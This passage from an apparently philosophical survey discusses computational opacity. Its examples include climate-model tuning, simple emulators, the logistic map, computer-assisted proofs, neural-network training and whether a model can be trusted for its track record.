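A fast algorithm also does not guarantee an explanation that people can follow. Suppose a linear model has 5,000 inputs with equal weights and outputs yes if at least half of them are 1. When all of them are 1, a computer can find a smallest sufficient reason almost instantly, but that reason contains 2,500 inputs. The same problem is NP-complete for trees, but in a tree of depth five, the path to any leaf gives a sufficient reason with at most five inputs, which may not be the smallest but is short enough for people to follow.

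## Climate simulations and problems without a general solution

Philosophers developed the idea of opacity for computer simulations of physical systems, such as climate models, and later applied it to neural networks. A climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into cells and calculates how temperature, wind and moisture change in each cell over successive short intervals. Nobody knows a general solution to the equations for moving air and water, so the computer has to work through every interval. Programmers build the model from modules for the atmosphere, the ocean, sea ice and land, so it might seem easy to decompose.

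### Modules tuned to one another

In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. This property makes decomposition work. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out within a room long before they even out between rooms. Over a short period, a person can study one room on its own. Over a longer period, they also need the average temperatures of the other rooms, but not the temperature of every cubicle.

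Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that climate models lack this property, although they look modular. The modules exchange results throughout a run, and modellers adjust them to one another until the whole model behaves realistically. It may then be impossible to trace an error in the model to one module. Lenhard and Winsberg concluded that such a model is extremely difficult or even impossible to understand through its parts. They also expected disagreement among climate models to persist.

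Modellers often tune clouds, for example. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so the model represents them with simplified formulas, and measurements do not fully determine the numbers in these formulas. Suppose a model's snow and ice are too dark, so its surface reflects 3 watts per square metre too little sunlight, averaged over the planet. The modellers don't know the cause, so they brighten the clouds until the total is right. Years later, another group writes an accurate surface module. With these invented numbers, the errors in reflected sunlight are as follows:

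| Version of the model | Surface error | Cloud error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| With brighter clouds | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| With brighter clouds and the accurate surface module | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| With brighter clouds and the old surface module, after half the snow and ice melts | −1.5 | +3 | +1.5 |

The accurate module makes the whole model worse. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, and absorbing 3 watts less would cool it by roughly 0.8°C, even before additional ice cooled it further. Anyone who judged the new module by the model's overall performance would wrongly reject it. The last row shows that the two errors cancel in today's climate but not in the warmer one that the model is supposed to predict.

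Winsberg (2018) wrote that modellers do not always fully understand which features of a climate model account for its successes and failures. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, find the same kind of opacity in simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration compared these simulations with 11 observed properties, such as the size of the source and how much its brightness varies. None of the models built on standard assumptions matched all 11, though two matched the nine that do not concern variability. Six models with less standard assumptions matched all 11 at first, but each failed at least once when the researchers ran it for longer.

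The collaboration could not tell whether the error came from incomplete physics, a mistake in measuring or applying one of the 11 properties, or a numerical method that predicts one of them badly. But the same kind of simulation works well for the black hole in the galaxy M87, where a clear group of models matches the observations. So the number of steps in a simulation does not by itself determine whether people can trace its errors.

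One reply to Lenhard and Winsberg is that modellers can test some modules separately, for instance by running the atmosphere with observed sea temperatures instead of a simulated ocean. In the invented example, satellites could measure the sunlight reflected under clear skies, which would reveal that the surface was too dark. Another reply is that modellers can record what they tuned and why, so that later groups know which errors might be cancelling out. Doboszewski and Elder note that comparing different programs for the same physics can also reduce the uncertainty about black-hole simulations.

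These replies show that some errors can still be traced after tuning. But a module that does well with observed inputs may do badly with the slightly wrong inputs it gets from other modules. Testing combinations also takes a lot of computation, since 20 adjustable numbers with only two values each give 2²⁰, or about a million, versions of the model to run.

### What a simple emulator can explain

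Climate scientists also use emulators, which are much simpler models that reproduce some results of a full simulation. Like the surrogates for classifiers, an emulator can be useful for one question and misleading for another. One of the simplest treats the whole planet as a single body with a warming of T degrees:

C × (rate of change of T) = F − λT.

F is the extra energy the planet receives, λ is the additional heat it loses for each degree of warming, and C is its capacity to store heat. If F stays constant, this equation has a general solution:

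T after t years = (F/λ) × (1 − e^(−λt/C)).

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds roughly 4 watts per square metre. With the illustrative values λ = 1.25 and C = 10, the planet eventually warms by 4/1.25 = 3.2°C. After eight years it has warmed by 3.2 × (1 − e⁻¹), or about 2.0°C. A person can see from the formula why warming lags behind its cause and eventually levels off. More realistic emulators add the deep ocean, which takes up heat for centuries.

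The emulator cannot explain why λ is 1.25. Modellers usually choose λ to fit the full simulation, where its value depends on the combined effect of clouds, ice, water vapour and other processes. One simulation might have clouds that strongly amplify warming and ice that does so weakly, while another has the reverse, and both could give the same λ and therefore the same emulator. If two errors cancel in the full simulation, an emulator fitted to it will not reveal them. The emulator also cannot predict rainfall in a particular region, because it does not represent separate regions.

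The emulator has a general solution even though the simulation has none. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) offers an explanation. Mathematicians usually derive a formula for how a system develops by assuming that outside conditions are fixed. With feedback, the parts of the system change the conditions that constrain them, as when warming melts ice and the darker surface then absorbs more sunlight. This often makes it impossible to derive a useful formula for all the details, though a coarser description may still have one. For example, mathematicians can analyse how the total numbers of predators and prey rise and fall even if they cannot analyse each hunt in the same way.

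### Many steps and no general solution

A much smaller example separates having many steps from having no general solution. The biologist Robert May popularised the logistic map in 1976. It calculates the next value of x from the current one:

x → rx(1 − x).

Biologists use x for the size of a population, as a share of the largest possible size, and r for its growth rate. At r = 4 there is a formula that skips the intermediate steps. Let the starting value be sin²θ, the square of the sine of some angle θ. The next value is then 4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle, and the value after n steps is

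xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ).

If x starts at 0.51, θ is about 45.573 degrees. Doubling θ ten times gives about 46,667 degrees, and the squared sine of that angle is about 0.530. Applying the map ten times to 0.51 gives the same value.

There is also a formula at r = 2, but for most values of r nobody knows one. At r = 3.9, for example, a person who starts from 0.51 has to calculate 0.975, then 0.097, then 0.340, and so on. Each step takes two multiplications, so at ten seconds per multiplication, ten steps take 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Anyone can follow this calculation completely, even though the problem has no known general solution.

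The reverse also happens. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map without neighbouring regions sharing a colour. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) recounts how Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 with a program that checked 1,834 cases and ran for over a month. Nobody could check every step by hand, but the mathematicians knew exactly what the program was doing at each point. Greif counts such proofs as problems of computational tractability because their results follow from axioms.

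| Computation | Analytic solution, in Greif's sense | Can a person follow every step? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic map at r = 4, ten steps | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic map at r = 3.9, ten steps | None known | Yes |
| Four-colour proof | Yes | No |
| Climate simulation | None known | No |

A general solution does not guarantee good forecasts either. Stein and Raidl calculate that, at r = 4, starting the map at 0.52 instead of 0.51 gives 0.996 after ten steps instead of 0.530. The results differ so much because ten doublings in the formula increase the difference between the starting angles from 0.57 degrees to 587 degrees, more than one and a half full turns. A forecaster who knew the formula would still need an extremely precise starting value.

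Greif argues that understanding a numerical procedure better does not make the problem it approximates analytically solvable. Someone who understood every line of a climate model would still have to run it to find out what it predicts. Greif holds that opacity can become essential in such cases, and that neither reducing the model's complexity nor building another model of it can fully remove that opacity.

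This seems right about the missing formula, but it is less clear that a missing formula makes a computation opaque. A person who has worked through ten steps at r = 3.9 knows every element of that process, so by Humphreys' definition the process is not opaque to that person. Mathematicians can also learn a great deal about a problem they cannot solve in general. For r between 1 and 3, the population settles at 1 − 1/r. They can work out, without a formula for xₙ or a simulation, that each step close to that value multiplies any small deviation by about 2 − r. At r = 2.9 the factor is −0.9, so deviations shrink, while at r = 3.2 it is −1.2, so they grow and the population does not settle there.

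Greif does not think a model needs a general solution to be useful. Scientists can support a simulation with observations, experiments and background knowledge about the system it represents. In his view, the numerical procedure matters only to the extent that it affects the elements people need to understand.

### How a computation relates to the world

Greif also describes a source of opacity unrelated to the number of steps. A digital computer can carry out any procedure that consists of a finite set of exact instructions, so the same few operations can model populations, black holes or the economy. Greif compares these operations to letters, which represent nothing until they are part of a word, whereas a single brush stroke in a painting may represent a branch. Similarly, the multiplications in the logistic map don't show that x is the size of a population.

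He contrasts computer models with physical models such as a hydraulic machine that the economist Bill Phillips described in 1950, in which flowing water represents flows of money. The builder chooses tubes and valves that correspond to parts of an economy, so people can learn about the economy by watching the machine. A programmer could model the same economy with many different sets of instructions, so inspecting the instructions is not enough to determine which features represent something and which are only convenient for calculation.

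This problem seems milder for climate models than for neural networks. Climate modellers label their variables and take many of their equations from physics, so they can usually say which number stands for the temperature of a given cell. Nobody assigns a meaning to each weight in a neural network. Climate modellers still have to separate the parts of a model that represent physical processes from those included only for numerical reasons.

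Greif thinks the internal complexity of deep neural networks might be resolvable in principle, although the results might be out of reach or useless for humans. Resolving it would still leave open how the network relates to the world. He makes an exception for models that researchers design to resemble what they study, such as networks meant to process information as the brain does. The computational elements of such networks may correspond to something in the brain.

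### The dispute over neural networks

Florian Boge's distinction between two dimensions of opacity captures part of this problem. H-opacity concerns "how", and w-opacity concerns what the network has learned. Greif takes h-opacity to mean that an observer has no insight into how the model operates, but the definition that Stein and Raidl quote from Boge concerns how a network changes in response to data. Under that definition, a person could understand every calculation in a finished network and still face h-opacity about its training.

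Doboszewski and Elder give an example of w-opacity from cosmology. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a network on simulated galaxies, and it could estimate how much matter the universe contains to within about 10% from the properties of a single galaxy. But networks trained on one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and vice versa. They may have learned something about matter in the universe, or only something about the software that produced the galaxies. Tracing a network's multiplications would not settle this unless someone could also connect the results to real galaxies.

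Beisbart treats opacity as a matter of degree, which leaves less room for a sharp line between essential and removable opacity. On his account, the lack of a general solution matters to the extent that it makes the outcomes harder to understand. Ten steps at r = 3.9 would then be only slightly opaque, while a century of simulated weather would be very opaque.

Anders Søgaard asked in 2023 which properties of neural networks cause opacity. He separates inference-opacity, where experts cannot say why a network gives an output for an input, from training-opacity, where they cannot say how the data led to its parameters. He considers five properties: size, continuous values, nonlinearity, hidden units without a defined meaning, and training on small batches of data in a particular order. To test them, he adds one property at a time to a small, transparent model, such as a short decision tree,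 and asks whether the model becomes opaque.

Size is the only property that passes the test for inference-opacity. A decision tree with millions of conditions is opaque, but a small one is transparent even if it is nonlinear or uses continuous values. For training-opacity, the important property is training in small batches, unless the result is guaranteed not to depend on their order. A network with only two weights can be easy to use and still have an opaque training history, because each weight may depend on thousands of examples and their order.

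If Søgaard is right, most of the difficulty in explaining a network's outputs is a problem of computational tractability. That would favour Greif's four remedies, which are all meant to make a model's complexity manageable. But the test adds one property at a time, so it could miss opacity that arises only when several properties combine. Søgaard replies that he found no small model that was inference-opaque. He also limits his analysis to what happens inside the network, so it does not cover Greif's question about how the network relates to the world.

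Stein and Raidl take up the training process itself, which the four remedies leave aside. In the usual method, each step changes every weight according to

new weight = old weight − ε × slope of the loss,

where ε sets the size of the step. Like the logistic map, this rule calculates each state from the one before. Simple cases have a general solution. If the loss is kw²/2 for a single weight w, the slope is kw, so each step multiplies w by 1 − εk. With εk = 0.1, the weight after ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its starting value. In a realistic network, the slope for one weight depends on all the others, and changing that weight affects the slopes for the others in turn. Stein and Raidl suggest that this feedback may be why researchers have struggled to find a useful theory of how the weights develop.

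Stein and Raidl identify two more sources of difficulty. One is sensitivity to the starting weights. In one experiment they cite, a single parameter of the distribution that supplied those weights determined whether training worked at all. The other is sensitivity to the data. Koh and Liang altered one training image in a way that people could not see, and the trained network's predictions changed for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, since these properties are fundamental to how networks learn.

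Their evidence shows that training is hard to predict, but it doesn't establish that people can never understand it. They acknowledge an important difference from climate science, where modellers can only approximate the real atmosphere. Machine-learning researchers have the exact rule, the starting weights and the data, and can repeat a run, but they often can't say even roughly what will happen without running the training. In the small adding network, Nanda and colleagues found the gradual process behind the sudden improvement, but they could not predict when the improvement would come.

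### Trusting a model for its record

People might have good reason to trust a model's results even if they cannot remove its opacity. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this position in 2018 under the name computational reliabilism. They argue that researchers are justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The researchers do not have to know how the process works, just as a biologist can use a microscope without knowing much about optics.

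Doboszewski and Elder apply this idea to a search for asteroids in images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers first found 1,488 asteroid trails by eye. Researchers used these trails to train an opaque classifier, which found 2,487 more possible trails in the full archive. Scientists checked the new trails and confirmed 1,701, or about 68%. The classifier alone was therefore not very reliable. The combined procedure was reliable because people could recognise a real trail without knowing how the classifier had found it.

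For black-hole imaging, Doboszewski and Elder recommend training an algorithm on a wide range of physical possibilities and tracking any bias that its design introduces. People should first test it where other methods have already given results. In other cases, they should trust it only if independent methods agree. Meeting these conditions requires knowledge of the data and the other methods, but not of the algorithm's internal steps. For example, the PRIMO algorithm produced a sharper image of the black hole in M87 after training on about 30,000 simulated images. The same training data would be less trustworthy for Sagittarius A*, because no simulation matches all the observations of it.

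The main objection is that a good record provides only inductive support. Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that decides whether four colours are enough for a given case and has never been wrong. If it answered yes in all 1,834 cases of the four-colour theorem, mathematicians would have strong evidence for the theorem but, according to Duede and Davey, not mathematical knowledge of it. They would not know what procedure the network had followed, so they could not treat its answer as the result of mathematical reasoning. If the network also produced a formal proof, a transparent program could check each step, and mathematicians could then rely on the proof even if the network stayed opaque and the proof was too long for anyone to read.

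This objection applies only partly to climate models. Nobody expects a mathematical proof of a climate forecast, but a model's record of success covers only the conditions in which it has been tested. Nobody can yet check a forecast for the end of the century against the climate of that time. Modellers can test a simulation on past climates and compare it with other models, but agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share code or were tuned to the same observations.

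The logistic map shows how a good record can mislead. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a population with growth rate r will always settle at 1 − 1/r. The prediction is correct for every r between 1 and 3, so tests in that range would give the forecaster a perfect record. At r = 3.2 the forecaster would predict 0.69, but the population ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. The earlier tests don't reveal this, but someone who knows the map can work out beforehand that the prediction will fail above 3, even without a general solution.
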